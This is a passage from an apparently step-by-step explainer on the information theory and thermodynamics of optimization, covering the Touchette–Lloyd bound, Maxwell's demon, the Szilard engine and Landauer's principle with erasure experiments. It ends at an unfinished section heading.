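A player who sees the first k bits can copy them and fill in the rest with ones. This wins for one string per possible beginning, or 2ᵏ strings in all, so for k up to 4 the output is 00000 with probability (2ᵏ + 1)/32. A player who sees all five bits always wins.

To apply the theorem we need M, which is 1 bit. A fixed guess merges at most two states, the guessed string and 00000, and this removes at most 1 bit. It removes exactly 1 bit if the computer chooses between those two strings with equal probability. Guessing at random doesn't remove more, because the entropy of a mixture of distributions is at least the average entropy of its parts.

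| Bits seen | Entropy of the output | Fall from 5 bits | Limit on the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

Seeing two bits lowers the entropy by only about 0.3 bits compared with the best blind play, while the theorem's upper limit is 3 bits. Seeing one more bit can also lower the entropy by more than one bit, as the fifth does when it takes the entropy from 2.83 bits to 0. Touchette and Lloyd summarize their result as one bit of information being worth at most one bit of extra entropy reduction. That is true of the total reduction, counted from M, but not of each additional bit that a player sees.

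### Environments that raise entropy

In a harsher version of the game, a match still gives 00000, but a wrong guess gives one of the other 31 strings at random. Suppose the computer chooses between only two strings, with equal probability. A player who sees the choice always gets 00000, so the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0. The best blind player guesses right half the time, so the entropy rises by 2.48 bits to 3.48.

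The correct M here is 0, because a blind player can keep the entropy at zero when the computer's string is known in advance. The limit is therefore 1 bit, exactly what the sighted player achieves. *Proof Explained* uses this environment to warn against reading M as the best blind result from the same start. That reading would give a limit of −2.48 + 1 = −1.48 bits, which the sighted player easily beats. Compared with the best blind play from the same start, observing one bit increased the entropy reduction by 3.48 bits.

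Touchette and Lloyd tried the theorem on a chaotic system, a number x between 0 and 1 that changes at each step by the rule

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ (1 − xₙ)

When r is 3.78, the distance between nearby values of x grows by a factor of about 1.5 per step on average, which adds about 0.59 bits to the entropy of x. A controller can hold x near a chosen point by measuring x and adjusting r slightly, but by the theorem it needs at least 0.59 bits of information per step to stop the entropy from rising. Equivalently, the controller cannot confine x to an interval narrower than about 1.5 times the precision of its measurements.

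In simulations of about 10,000 trajectories, with four different target points, the intervals were all slightly wider than the theoretical minimum. Touchette and Lloyd think this may be because the calculation of the minimum treats r as constant and x as evenly spread over the interval. While the controller runs, the entropy of x stays nearly level, so a comparison of before and after would show no effect. The effect becomes obvious once someone switches the controller off and x starts to wander again.

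### How much one observed bit can unlock

John Wentworth, whose argument about utility and description length appears in Step 1, conjectured that a system can gain at most one bit of optimization by observing one bit. To make this precise, he imagined giving the system a randomly chosen goal and measuring how many bits of information about the goal someone could infer from the outcome.

His simplest example fits the conjecture. The outcome is 0 if the action matches a hidden random bit and 1 if it doesn't. A system that can't see the bit can't affect the probability of either outcome. Seeing it lets the system choose the outcome, so observing one bit allows one bit of optimization.

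A password lock is a counterexample to the conjecture. Suppose a million-bit message gets through only with the right 50-bit password, and the outcome is otherwise all zeros. A guess is right with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so knowing the password raises the average amount that gets through from about a billionth of a bit to a million bits. Wentworth credited attempts by a commenter, Yair Halberstadt, with leading him to this counterexample.

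The discussion also produced a counterexample with a single observed bit. An n-bit number gets through only if its parity (odd or even) matches a hidden bit. A sender who sees the hidden bit can convey n − 1 bits, while one who doesn't can convey only about n/2. Wentworth then guessed that one observed bit could at most roughly double optimization, but a commenter saw no reason to expect any limit.

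When the hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a short argument supports Wentworth. A blind system can guess the bit and act as the sighted one would. The guess is right half the time, so the blind system conveys at least half as much information as the sighted one, minus at most 1 bit because the observer doesn't know whether the guess was right. The sighted system therefore conveys at most 2 bits more than twice what the best blind system conveys.

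The lock doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd's limit. If a display of a million random binary digits resets to all zeros when someone enters the password, a person who knows the password lowers the entropy by a million bits using 50 bits of mutual information. But M is a million bits, because it allows a start in which the password is known in advance. The limit is therefore 1,000,050 bits, which is correct but almost uninformative.

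*Do-Divergence* proves a bound that is more informative here. It compares a policy with a blinded version of itself, which takes each action equally often but ignores what it observes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting distributions of outcomes cannot exceed the mutual information between actions and observations:

D(P(Y) ‖ P_blinded(Y)) ≤ I(observation; A)

Entering a random password clears the display with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so the divergence is 50 bits. With the blinded policy as the baseline measure, the optimization power of clearing the display is also 50 bits. The rest of the million-bit fall depends on the lock, which somebody had to build. A commenter on Wentworth's question similarly argued that a few bits can have such large effects only where the world already contains something like a lock. The divergence doesn't show which way the outcome moved, since a policy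 that used its observations to scramble the display would also have a positive divergence.

### Inferring what an agent knows

One can turn the theorem around to get a lower limit on the information in an agent's actions:

I(X; A) ≥ H(X) − H(Y) − M

An observer who knows the dynamics and sees only the states before and after can use this limit without watching the agent. In the guessing game, the output entropy is 2.83 bits, a fall of 2.17 bits, so the player's guesses must carry at least 1.17 bits about the computer's string. They actually carry 4 bits. *Proof Explained* gets a better estimate by changing the test. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the same player always wins, the entropy falls by 4 bits, and the lower limit rises to 3 bits. In the harsher game, where M is zero, the same change raises the limit to the correct value of 4 bits.

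Mutual information is necessary for any fall in entropy larger than M, but it isn't sufficient. A player who sees all five bits and always enters the exact opposite string has 5 bits of mutual information but doesn't lower the entropy at all.

It also does not show that the agent has a world model, an internal representation of its surroundings that it could use for prediction. The float in a toilet tank rises with the water and closes the valve, so the valve's position carries information about the water level. This is a sighted policy by the definition above, but few people would say that the valve has a model of the tank. The theorem covers a single step and does not deal with memory or prediction.

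It also counts only information about the initial state, since it takes the dynamics as given. In the discussion of Wentworth's question, one participant said that knowing which catalyst to use in the Haber process lets people make huge quantities of food and explosives. Another replied that this is knowledge of laws and not of the state of the world. Knowledge of laws is a large part of what people usually mean by a world model, and *Proof Explained* leaves proving a similar theorem for it as an open problem.

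*Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) cites the Touchette–Lloyd theorem as an early step toward determining whether successful systems must represent the world. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumes that the agent's performance is on average close to the best possible, which is a stronger assumption than a fall in entropy. From this he derives that the agent must have a world model and a memory that works somewhat like beliefs.

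### Why the theorem is not a law of thermodynamics

X can be any variable with probabilities, including the faces of coins or a string inside a computer. Touchette and Lloyd (2004) write that their results don't rely on thermodynamic or even physical principles, and indeed their proof uses only general properties of Shannon entropy.

The proof of the theorem in Touchette and Lloyd's 2000 letter starts from the conservation of entropy in a closed system, but this conserved entropy is a mathematical device. Touchette and Lloyd obtain the closed system by adding auxiliary variables to whatever they are studying, and they note that these variables need not have any physical significance. The letter can give a different impression, partly because it derives limits on blind control from the second law.

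The theorem also allows dynamics that merge states, as when wiping a whiteboard turns every possible text into the same blank surface. By Liouville's theorem, the complete microstates of an isolated system can't merge. If X is a complete microstate and each action only makes it evolve reversibly, M is zero, and every bit of reduction requires a bit of mutual information. For a coarse variable, M can be as large as all of the initial entropy, because the differences between the initial states can end up in things X doesn't describe. For example, the cloth that wiped the whiteboard now has ink on it, and the marble has slightly warmed the bowl.

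## Step 3: Count the physical entropy of everything involved

To test a claim that an agent physically lowered entropy, we need to add up the entropy changes of the target it acted on, the agent itself, including its memory, and the surroundings that exchanged heat or matter with either. A claim that covers only the target may be correct, but we can't draw any conclusions about the second law from it.

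When a freezer turns 250 grams of water at 0 °C into ice, it removes 334 joules per gram, or 83,500 joules in all. At 273 kelvin, this lowers the water's entropy by 306 joules per kelvin. If the motor uses 40,000 joules of electricity, the kitchen, at 293 kelvin, receives 123,500 joules of heat and its entropy rises by 421 joules per kelvin. The freezer and its thermostat end the cycle as they began, so their entropy does not change. Total entropy therefore rises by 115 joules per kelvin, and the power station adds more. The total would fall only if the motor used less than about 6,100 joules.

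The difference is far larger for the sorted deck of cards. A person gives off roughly 100 watts of heat, so five minutes of sorting adds about 100 joules per kelvin of entropy to the room, or 10²⁵ bits, while the order of the cards accounts for 226 bits.

### How four states can become one

Step 2 ended with the fact that complete microstates of an isolated system never merge. *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition*, an essay Yudkowsky published in 2008, uses small tables to show how a target can nevertheless go from many possible states to one. In the first, a refrigerator has an inside with four possible states and an outside with eight, which makes 32 joint states. (Yudkowsky calls the inside Y and the outside X.) The outside starts in state 1, and the inside could be in any of its four states:

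| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Outside 1, inside 1 | Outside 2, inside 1 |
| Outside 1, inside 2 | Outside 4, inside 1 |
| Outside 1, inside 3 | Outside 6, inside 1 |
| Outside 1, inside 4 | Outside 8, inside 1 |

The inside always ends in state 1, so its Shannon entropy falls from 2 bits to 0. But the four joint states have four different successors, and halving the number of the outside's final state gives the inside's starting state. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a process in which the outside stays in state 2 while all four states of the inside turn into state 1. Liouville's theorem rules this out because it would merge four joint states into one.

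The outside now has four possible states, so its entropy has risen by exactly 2 bits. But Yudkowsky supposes that an observer finds it too much trouble to track which of states 2 to 8 are possible and allows for all seven. The entropy of the outside is then log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits, and the total has gone up by 0.8 bits. This increase comes from the coarser description, not from the physics, and the derivation of the second law later in this section depends on the same kind of loss of detail.

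The tables also help interpret one definition of an optimizing system. *The ground of optimization* defines it as a physically closed system, containing both the optimizer and what it optimizes, that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations to a small set of target configurations. No closed system could converge this way in its complete microstates, so the configurations must describe only part of the system, such as the position of every brick in a house.

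In Yudkowsky's second table, a Maxwell's demon already knows the state of some water. (Maxwell's demon is an imaginary being that lowers the entropy of a gas by tracking its molecules.) The demon's memory and the water each have four equally likely states, and they always match:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Memory 1, water 1 | Memory 1, water 1 |
| Memory 2, water 2 | Memory 2, water 1 |
| Memory 3, water 3 | Memory 3, water 1 |
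| Memory 4, water 4 | Memory 4, water 1 |

The memory and the water each have 2 bits of entropy, and they share 2 bits of mutual information, so their joint entropy is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 bits. Afterwards the memory still has 2 bits, the water has none, and they share no mutual information, so the joint entropy is still 2 bits. The water has lost 2 bits without any other part gaining entropy, because the demon has used up its information about the water.

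The table covers only 4 of the 16 possible combinations. One reversible rule that fits the table moves the water back n − 1 states when the memory holds the number n, wrapping around from the first state to the last. If the memory is unrelated to the water, the water remains equally likely to be in any state, so its entropy stays at 2 bits. If the memory shows only whether the water is in the first two states or the last two, the demon can remove 1 bit. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a demon with blind faith in its guesses about molecules. If blind faith worked, one could turn warm water into electricity and ice cubes.

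### The bound for a reversible process

Both tables are instances of one inequality. As in Step 2, let X be the target's state before the process and Y its state afterwards. Let A and A′ be the complete state of the agent, including its memory, before and after. For now, assume that target and agent together form an isolated system. A reversible process sends different joint states to different joint states, so it only relabels them, and the joint entropy stays the same:

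H(X, A) = H(Y, A′)

The joint entropy of two things is the sum of their entropies minus their mutual information. Writing this out on both sides and rearranging gives

H(X) − H(Y) = I(X; A) − I(Y; A′) + H(A′) − H(A)

Since mutual information is never negative, dropping I(Y; A′) can only make the right-hand side larger:

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ I(X; A) + [H(A′) − H(A)]

Now add surroundings that start in a state E, independent of target and agent, and end in a state E′. The joint entropy of all three is again constant, and at the end it cannot exceed the sum of the three separate entropies. It follows that

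H(X) − H(Y) ≤ I(X; A) + [H(A′) − H(A)] + [H(E′) − H(E)]

The target can therefore lose only as much entropy as the agent already knew about it, plus whatever the agent and the surroundings gain. The refrigerator reaches this limit by adding 2 bits to the surroundings, and the demon reaches it by using the 2 bits it already knew about the target. Touchette and Lloyd's limit in Step 2 instead uses a single number, M, for all the entropy that control can remove without observing the target, wherever that entropy goes.

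The surroundings have to start out independent of the target. If they already carry information about it, the limit needs another term for that information. Hahn's spins, which became magnetized again by themselves, are an example, because their directions were still correlated with the slightly different magnetic fields around them. The inequality holds for any variables that evolve reversibly, but conclusions about physical entropy require counting everything physical that changes.

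### Heat, memory and existing knowledge

*Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, a post from about December 2025 by Daniel C and Aram Ebtekar, starts from the picture of an agent that funnels many starting points into a few outcomes. It asks how an agent can do this if the total entropy must not fall, and answers that the agent can release heat into the surroundings, move the entropy into its own memory, or use up mutual information that it already has. These correspond to the three terms of the bound. For a target that loses 2 bits in the ideal case, the changes are:

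| How the target loses 2 bits | Target | Agent | Surroundings | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release heat | −2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Store a record in memory | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Use existing knowledge | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

In each row, the first three changes minus the change in mutual information add up to zero.

Everyday agents mostly release heat, as the freezer does. Maxwell's demon, when it starts out knowing nothing, moves entropy into its memory instead. Daniel C and Ebtekar explain why it must keep a record. If you find a molecule on the right side of a box, it may have been there all along, or the demon may have let it through from the left. The gas looks the same either way. Since the process is reversible, something must still distinguish the two histories, and if that isn't in the surroundings, it must be in the demon.

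One can split this into two steps. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, describe a demon with a blank memory, 0, and a target in state x. The demon first copies the state and then uses the copy to clear the target:

(0, x) → (x, x) → (x, 0)

The second step is the same as in Yudkowsky's demon table, so storing a record means acquiring mutual information and then using it up. The demon can't finish with (x, 0) → (0, 0), because every x would then end in the same joint state. To clear the last copy, the demon has to move the entropy elsewhere, and Step 4 covers the heat this produces.

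Yudkowsky writes that one system cannot gain mutual information about another without interacting with it and doing thermodynamic work. He is right about the interaction, but the claim about work is too strong for a demon with a blank memory. If copying leaves the target unchanged, the constant joint entropy implies that each bit of mutual information gained adds one bit to the memory's entropy. The demon uses up blank memory, but Ebtekar and Hutter show that it could in principle make the copy without increasing the total entropy. Yudkowsky mentions the view that the work is needed to erase old records, but calls the distinction a matter of words and perspective. The two accounts give the same total over a full cycle, but not for a single observation.

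A demon's memory also limits how much it can lower entropy. Lloyd's 1989 paper *Use of mutual information to decrease entropy* calculates that a demon can lower the entropy of its surroundings by the difference between the maximum entropy of its recording device and the device's initial entropy. A blank one-terabyte drive holds 8 × 10¹² bits, less than one part in 10¹³ of the entropy in a glass of water. Lloyd concludes that a demon with human-scale recorders could achieve only a negligible reduction in a gas. By the bound above, the recorder's own entropy has to rise by at least as much as the entropy of the surroundings falls, although Lloyd writes in the abstract that the reduction happens without a compensating increase in entropy.

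Lloyd's argument allows that a system strongly correlated with its environment could use this existing knowledge to greatly lower the environment's entropy without raising entropy elsewhere. Lloyd's example is a contracting universe that some boundary condition forces into a low-entropy state when it is small. Correlations between particles from the period of expansion would then let the particles behave like Maxwell's demons. To do the same to something like a glass of water, an ordinary agent would first have to acquire roughly 10²⁵ bits of information about it.

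### One cycle of a demon's engine

An engine devised by the physicist Leo Szilard shows how the entries change when a demon extracts energy from heat. A box in contact with its surroundings contains a single molecule. The demon puts in a partition and records which half the molecule is in. It then lets the molecule push the partition toward the empty half, which can lift a small weight. The energy comes from the surroundings as heat. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) follows the cycle bit by bit:

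| Stage | Molecule's position | Memory | Mutual information | Change in surroundings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition in place | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the measurement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After the expansion | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| After clearing the memory | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total entropy is 1 bit at every stage. After the expansion, the surroundings have lost one bit of thermodynamic entropy, so someone who left out the memory would report a violation of the second law. The memory holds the missing bit, and clearing the memory returns that bit to the surroundings.

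These numbers assume that every step runs slowly enough to be reversible. *Maxwell's demon and the management of ignorance in stochastic thermodynamics* (2015) studies a demon whose steps aren't reversible. Its measurement heats the environment, and uncertainty about the system, demon and environment together goes up on average. If the demon doesn't use the measurement, the system and demon drift back to equilibrium, and total entropy rises further. If it does, it can turn some heat back into stored energy, which makes the overall increase smaller but doesn't eliminate it. Ebtekar and Hutter likewise find that when two systems no longer interact, any mutual information they lose counts as an increase in total entropy.

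To keep working, an agent needs somewhere to put its old records. Ebtekar and Hutter illustrate this with an artificial organism whose memory holds 20 characters of 6 bits each. At the start, 5 characters are incompressible waste and the other 15 are zeros. To write its genome over 12 random characters in its environment, the organism swaps them for 12 of its zeros and copies the genome into the cleared space. It then exchanges the 17 characters of waste it now holds for a 17-character string of food, "YummyAlphabetSoup", and compresses the food to 5 characters, so it has 15 zeros again.

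The part of the environment where the copied genome now sits has lost 72 bits of entropy, but the random characters still exist in the adjacent space where the food used to be. If we count the food at its compressed length and the copied genome as zero, because the organism already has the original, the total is 132 bits both before and after the cycle.

### Why the total rises instead of staying level

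In these ideal examples, the total entropy stays the same. Real processes raise it, although the Gibbs entropy of an exact distribution over microstates never changes. To derive the increase, Daniel C and Ebtekar sketch an argument from Ebtekar's work with Hutter that uses a coarse description of the whole system.

We can divide phase space into small cells of equal volume and write P(y | x) for the fraction of the points in cell x that are in cell y one time step later. For every x, these fractions add up to 1 over all y, because each point ends up in some cell. They also add up to 1 over all x for every y, because volume is preserved by Liouville's theorem, so the points that arrive in a cell previously occupied the same total volume as that cell.

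The next step is an assumption: to predict where the system goes, it is enough to know its present cell, as if it could be anywhere in that cell with equal probability. A process with this property is called Markovian. Let μ(x) be the probability of cell x before the time step and ν(y) the probability of cell y after it, and assume that every μ(x) is positive. When the system moves from x to y, its surprisal changes by

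σ = log₂ μ(x) − log₂ ν(y)

Now average 2^(−σ), which is ν(y)/μ(x), over all possible moves. A move from x to y has probability μ(x) P(y | x), so μ(x) cancels:

average of 2^(−σ) = Σ_y ν(y) Σ_x P(y | x) = Σ_y ν(y) = 1

By Jensen's inequality, the average of 2^(−σ) is at least 2 raised to minus the average of σ. The average of σ therefore cannot be negative, and this average is exactly the change in entropy:

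H(ν) − H(μ) ≥ 0

If the cells have different volumes, one adds the logarithm of the cell's volume to its surprisal, and the proof works as before.

For example, say a system has two cells and a 0.1 probability of switching cells at each step. If it starts in the first cell with probability 0.9, that probability is 0.82 one step later, and the entropy has risen from 0.47 to 0.68 bits. A single move can still lower the system's surprisal. With probability 0.01, the system starts in the less likely cell and moves to the more likely one, and its surprisal falls by about 3 bits.

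This derivation of the second law needs the Markovian assumption as well as reversibility. Daniel C and Ebtekar write as if reversible physics provided a division into cells that is at least approximately Markovian. Ebtekar and Hutter are more careful and call it an open problem when a division is approximately Markovian. They show that the assumption is compatible with reversible laws, using a toy system with a visible cell and an endless row of hidden digits. At each step the row shifts by one place, and the next digit helps determine the next visible cell. The complete system is deterministic and reversible. But if the digits start out random, the visible cell follows an exactly Markovian process, and its entropy rises.

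A weaker result holds without the assumption. If several parts start out independent, their separate entropies add up to their joint entropy. The joint entropy then stays constant and can never exceed the sum, so the sum can't end up lower than it started. But after the parts have interacted, they are usually correlated, and the same argument can't show that the next interaction will raise the sum again. Ebtekar and Hutter object that arguments of this kind work only once.

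### Lowering a subsystem's entropy is not evading the second law

An agent can lower the physical entropy of a subsystem. The freezer lowers the entropy of the water by 306 joules per kelvin, and Szilard's demon lowers the entropy of its surroundings by one bit until it clears its memory. But neither fights or evades the second law, which applies to total entropy. The total stayed constant for the ideal demon and rose for the freezer. The freezer doesn't slow the overall increase either, since running it produced 115 joules per kelvin that a glass of water left at 0 °C would not have.

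The nearest thing to an exception is a part of a larger system that steadily absorbs heat from surroundings at a single temperature. Leighton (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be a Maxwell Demon?*, notes growing evidence that such parts are common in biology. For part k of a system in a steady state, the second law takes the form

−Q_k/T − I_k ≥ 0

where Q_k is the heat flowing into the part per second and I_k the rate at which its own changes add to the correlations within the system, in matching units. The part can absorb heat, so that Q_k is positive, provided that it uses up correlations fast enough. Seen alone, it would appear to violate the second law. But in a steady state, the other parts must rebuild the correlations at the same rate, so the I_k add up to zero. Adding the inequalities for all the parts then shows that the system as a whole cannot absorb heat on balance.

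Leighton also calculates how often a randomly assembled system would contain such a part. With two parts, the probability is one half. It falls at least exponentially as the number of parts grows, and is around one in a million for six parts with two states each. Leighton concludes that a large system of this kind must have arisen through some form of selection. The calculation is evidence against random interactions, but it doesn't cover interactions that are regular for some other reason, such as a repeating chemical structure.

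## Step 4: Convert bits into heat only where the conversion holds

According to Landauer's principle, erasing one unknown bit in surroundings at temperature T releases on average at least k_B T ln 2 of heat. At 300 kelvin this comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K × 300 K × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J

Multiplying a number of bits by this figure gives a minimum amount of heat, in joules, only if a physical system held those bits and a procedure erased them without using their values.

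In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that computers inevitably contain devices whose output doesn't determine their input. He called such operations logically irreversible and concluded that each must generate heat, typically of the order of k_B T. Resetting a memory cell to 0 is logically irreversible, because the cell ends at 0 wherever it started. An AND gate that discards its inputs is also logically irreversible, because three of the four input pairs give 0. If the inputs are random, the gate reduces 2 bits of entropy to 0.81 bits, so it must release at least 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K.

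### Where the bound comes from

Let X be the complete state of the memory before the reset and Y its state afterwards, and let E and E′ be the states of the surroundings. The memory and the surroundings start out independent and evolve reversibly together, so their joint entropy stays constant, as in Step 3:

H(X) + H(E) = H(Y) + H(E′) − I(Y; E′)

The surroundings start in equilibrium at temperature T, where the probability of a microstate with energy ε is proportional to e^(−ε/k_B T). In a code made for this distribution, the codeword for that microstate has ε/(k_B T ln 2) bits, plus a constant. If the surroundings absorb heat Q on average, the average codeword therefore grows by Q/(k_B T ln 2) bits. Its length was H(E) at the start. At the end it is H(E′) + D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the final distribution of the surroundings and the equilibrium they started in.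 Combining this with the first equation gives

Q/(k_B T ln 2) = [H(X) − H(Y)] + I(Y; E′) + D

The last two terms are never negative, so each bit of entropy that the memory loses requires at least k_B T ln 2 of heat.

*Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime* (Aimet, Tajik and colleagues, 2024) uses a quantum version of this equation that also allows for initial correlations. The researchers measured its terms in two ultracold clouds of rubidium atoms, treating one stretch of the clouds as the system and the rest as its surroundings. The results agreed with theory, but the experiment did not involve erasing a bit.

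The figure of 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules applies only if the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is 0 nine times in ten, it has 0.47 bits of entropy, and the minimum falls to 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The entropy also has to leave as heat, rather than go into another memory or use up existing knowledge. T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat, so in surroundings at 3 kelvin the minimum is a hundred times smaller.

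The two states of the memory must also have the same internal entropy. If state 0 corresponds to four times as many microstates as state 1, all with the same energy, a cell in state 0 has 2 bits more internal entropy than a cell in state 1. If we count the internal entropy of state 1 as zero, a cell with a random bit has 1 bit of entropy for its value and an average of 1 bit of internal entropy, or 2 bits in total. After a reset to 0 the cell still has 2 bits, so the reset need not release any heat. A reset to 1 leaves it with 0 bits, so the minimum heat is twice the usual amount. The review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes an experiment with an asymmetric memory in which erasure could take less than k_B T ln 2 of work.

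### Erasing a bit in the laboratory

*Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues, 2012) reports the first direct test of the principle, half a century after Landauer's paper. The experimenters trapped a silica bead two micrometers wide in water, using a laser that jumped between two points 10,000 times a second to create two wells side by side. The bead stored one bit by sitting in the left or the right well. While the barrier between the wells was more than 8 k_B T high, the bead typically stayed in its well for about 3,000 seconds. To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the barrier to 2.2 k_B T, moved the water so that it pushed the bead harder and harder toward one well, then stopped pushing and raised the barrier again.

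They filmed the bead and calculated the heat from its path and the force on it, usually averaging over more than 600 cycles. The slower the cycle, the closer the average came to the bound. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015), a longer account of the experiment, reports that a curve fitted to the best-tuned runs gave 0.72 k_B T for an infinitely slow cycle, compared with a theoretical 0.69. Pushing the bead for ten seconds released about 1.5 k_B T. The bound applies only to the average, and some single cycles released less heat than the bound or even absorbed heat, because random collisions with water molecules helped the bead across.

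The erasure often failed, with a success rate that leveled off at around 95 percent. For a success rate r, the bound becomes

k_B T [ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)]

which is only 0.37 k_B T at 90 percent. To compare their results with the full bound, the experimenters averaged over the cycles that ended in the correct well. This selection can matter. One setting succeeded about 80 percent of the time and released 0.26 k_B T over all cycles, which is above its own bound of 0.19. The successful cycles alone released 0.59 k_B T, less than the full bound. The experimenters also didn't measure the heat from moving the barrier, which they put at about 10 percent of the bound on the basis of simulations.

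Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided most of these problems. Their camera located a particle 200 nanometers wide every 10 milliseconds, and electrodes then pushed it as if it were in a double well. The barrier was 13 k_B T high, so the particle almost never crossed it by accident. Extrapolated to infinitely slow cycles, a full erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 k_B T of work. In a control experiment, they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but didn't push the particle toward either side, so it could end up in either well. This took 0.05 ± 0.03 k_B T. Because both procedures move the barrier, the control is the best evidence in these early tests that the work goes into reducing two possible states to one.

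These figures leave out the energy used by the equipment. Bérut's laser had a power of at least 15 milliwatts, so over a 40-second cycle it emitted at least 0.6 joules, about 2 × 10²⁰ times the bound.

Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) studied fast erasure in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, using a tiny vibrating cantilever as the memory. A simple procedure lasting about 0.2 seconds comes within 1 percent of the bound. For shorter procedures, the work above the bound grows in inverse proportion to the duration, down to about 2 milliseconds. Below that, the cantilever has no time to pass heat to the air. In the ideal case, squeezing two states into one then doubles the cantilever's temperature, which requires k_B T of work on average instead of 0.69 k_B T. At durations of about a millisecond, procedures found by machine learning needed a quarter of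 the work of the simple one and rarely failed.

Ordinary computer memory can't reach the bound even with unlimited time. Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025), in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, counted single electrons in a silicon memory cell at about 300 kelvin. The cell is a capacitor that stores a bit as extra or missing charge. Unlike the bead, it has only one well, so neither stored state is an equilibrium state, and the charge drains as soon as the transistor conducts. This initial discharge releases heat however slowly the rest of the erasure is done. The heat increased as they made the erasure more reliable. For a cell that fails about twice in a thousand attempts, their formula gives roughly 4.3 k_B T, six times the bound. They expect the same limitation in many other circuits made of transistors and capacitors.

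In *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, Dago and Bellon (2026) erased a bit with 78 percent of the work set by the Landauer bound. They also used a cantilever, with electronics that switched the force on it whenever it crossed from one well to the other. They delayed the switch until the cantilever was slightly past the middle, which extracted a little energy at each crossing and cooled the cantilever below the temperature of the air. Switching early had the opposite effect and raised the work to about 130 percent of the bound.

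Dago and Bellon don't claim to have refuted Landauer's principle. To delay the switch, the electronics must store which well the cantilever came from, so they act as a Maxwell's demon with a memory that the 78 percent doesn't include. If the delay were very long, the measured work would be zero, but erasing the bit stored in the electronics would then require exactly k_B T ln 2.

### A switch forced to 1

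In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky says that forcing a switch in an unknown position to 1 requires dumping one bit of entropy somewhere. Suppose the switch would otherwise have ended up at 0 or 1 with equal probability, for example because someone was about to set it by coin toss. Getting it to 1 then always counts as 1 bit of optimization power, but the heat released depends on the method.

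| How the switch gets to 1 | Optimization power | Minimum heat to set it | Minimum heat to clear the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced without looking | 1 bit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | no record |
| Looked at first, flipped if at 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J |
| Already known to be at 0, flipped | 1 bit | 0 | no new record |

The temperature is 300 kelvin, and the memory is blank and symmetric. Landauer's principle applies when a device forces the switch without looking. If the device looks first, the bit moves into the device's memory, as with the demon in Step 3, and releases no heat until someone clears the memory. If the switch always starts at 0, it has no entropy to lose, and flipping it is reversible.

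Yudkowsky is therefore right about his own case, although the bit doesn't have to leave as waste heat immediately. His claim doesn't apply to someone who knew the position all along.

Knowing the bead's position only helps if the procedure uses that knowledge. Bérut and his colleagues always knew which well the bead started in, but they point out in their 2015 account that this didn't affect their test, because they did the same thing to the bead in either case. Lowering the barrier makes the position random, and forcing the bead to one side then releases heat that a simple flip of the known bit would have avoided.

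None of this is noticeable with a real light switch. Pushing the switch with a few newtons over a few millimeters takes roughly a hundredth of a joule, more than 10¹⁸ times the minimum for one bit.

### Sorting a shuffled deck

A thoroughly shuffled deck has log₂ 52! = 225.6 bits of entropy in the order of its cards. In physical units this is

225.6 × 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ J/K ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻²¹ J/K

and erasing that many bits at 300 kelvin releases at least 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules of heat.

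A person who sorts the deck has to release this heat only when information about the original order is lost, which can happen after the last card is in place. The person looks at the cards while sorting, so this information passes into their eyes, brain and hands. If someone wrote down the original order, the 225.6 bits are still on the paper, and the list could be used to restore that order. If the deck had started in a known order, such as the reverse of the desired one, the minimum heat would be zero.

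Sorting the cards actually takes far more energy than the minimum. A person would give off most of their 100 watts without sorting. But even if sorting adds only 10 watts, that is 3,000 joules over five minutes, about 5 × 10²¹ times the minimum. A machine with a 10-watt motor that sorts the cards in one minute uses 600 joules, about 10²¹ times the minimum.

A computer can sort a list of 52 numbers without moving any cards. A laptop that draws 20 watts and takes a microsecond uses 2 × 10⁻⁵ joules, still 3 × 10¹³ times the minimum. Only part of this gap comes from the logic circuits. Bérut and colleagues wrote in 2012 that silicon circuits used about 1,000 times the Landauer bound per logic operation. At that efficiency, if sorting takes 250 comparisons of ten operations each, the circuits would use about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, some 10,000 times the minimum for the whole deck. The rest of the laptop's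 energy goes into moving data, lighting the screen and so on.

None of these ratios could have been estimated from the 225.6 bits. They depend on muscles, motors and transistors.

### Why optimization power doesn't determine the heat

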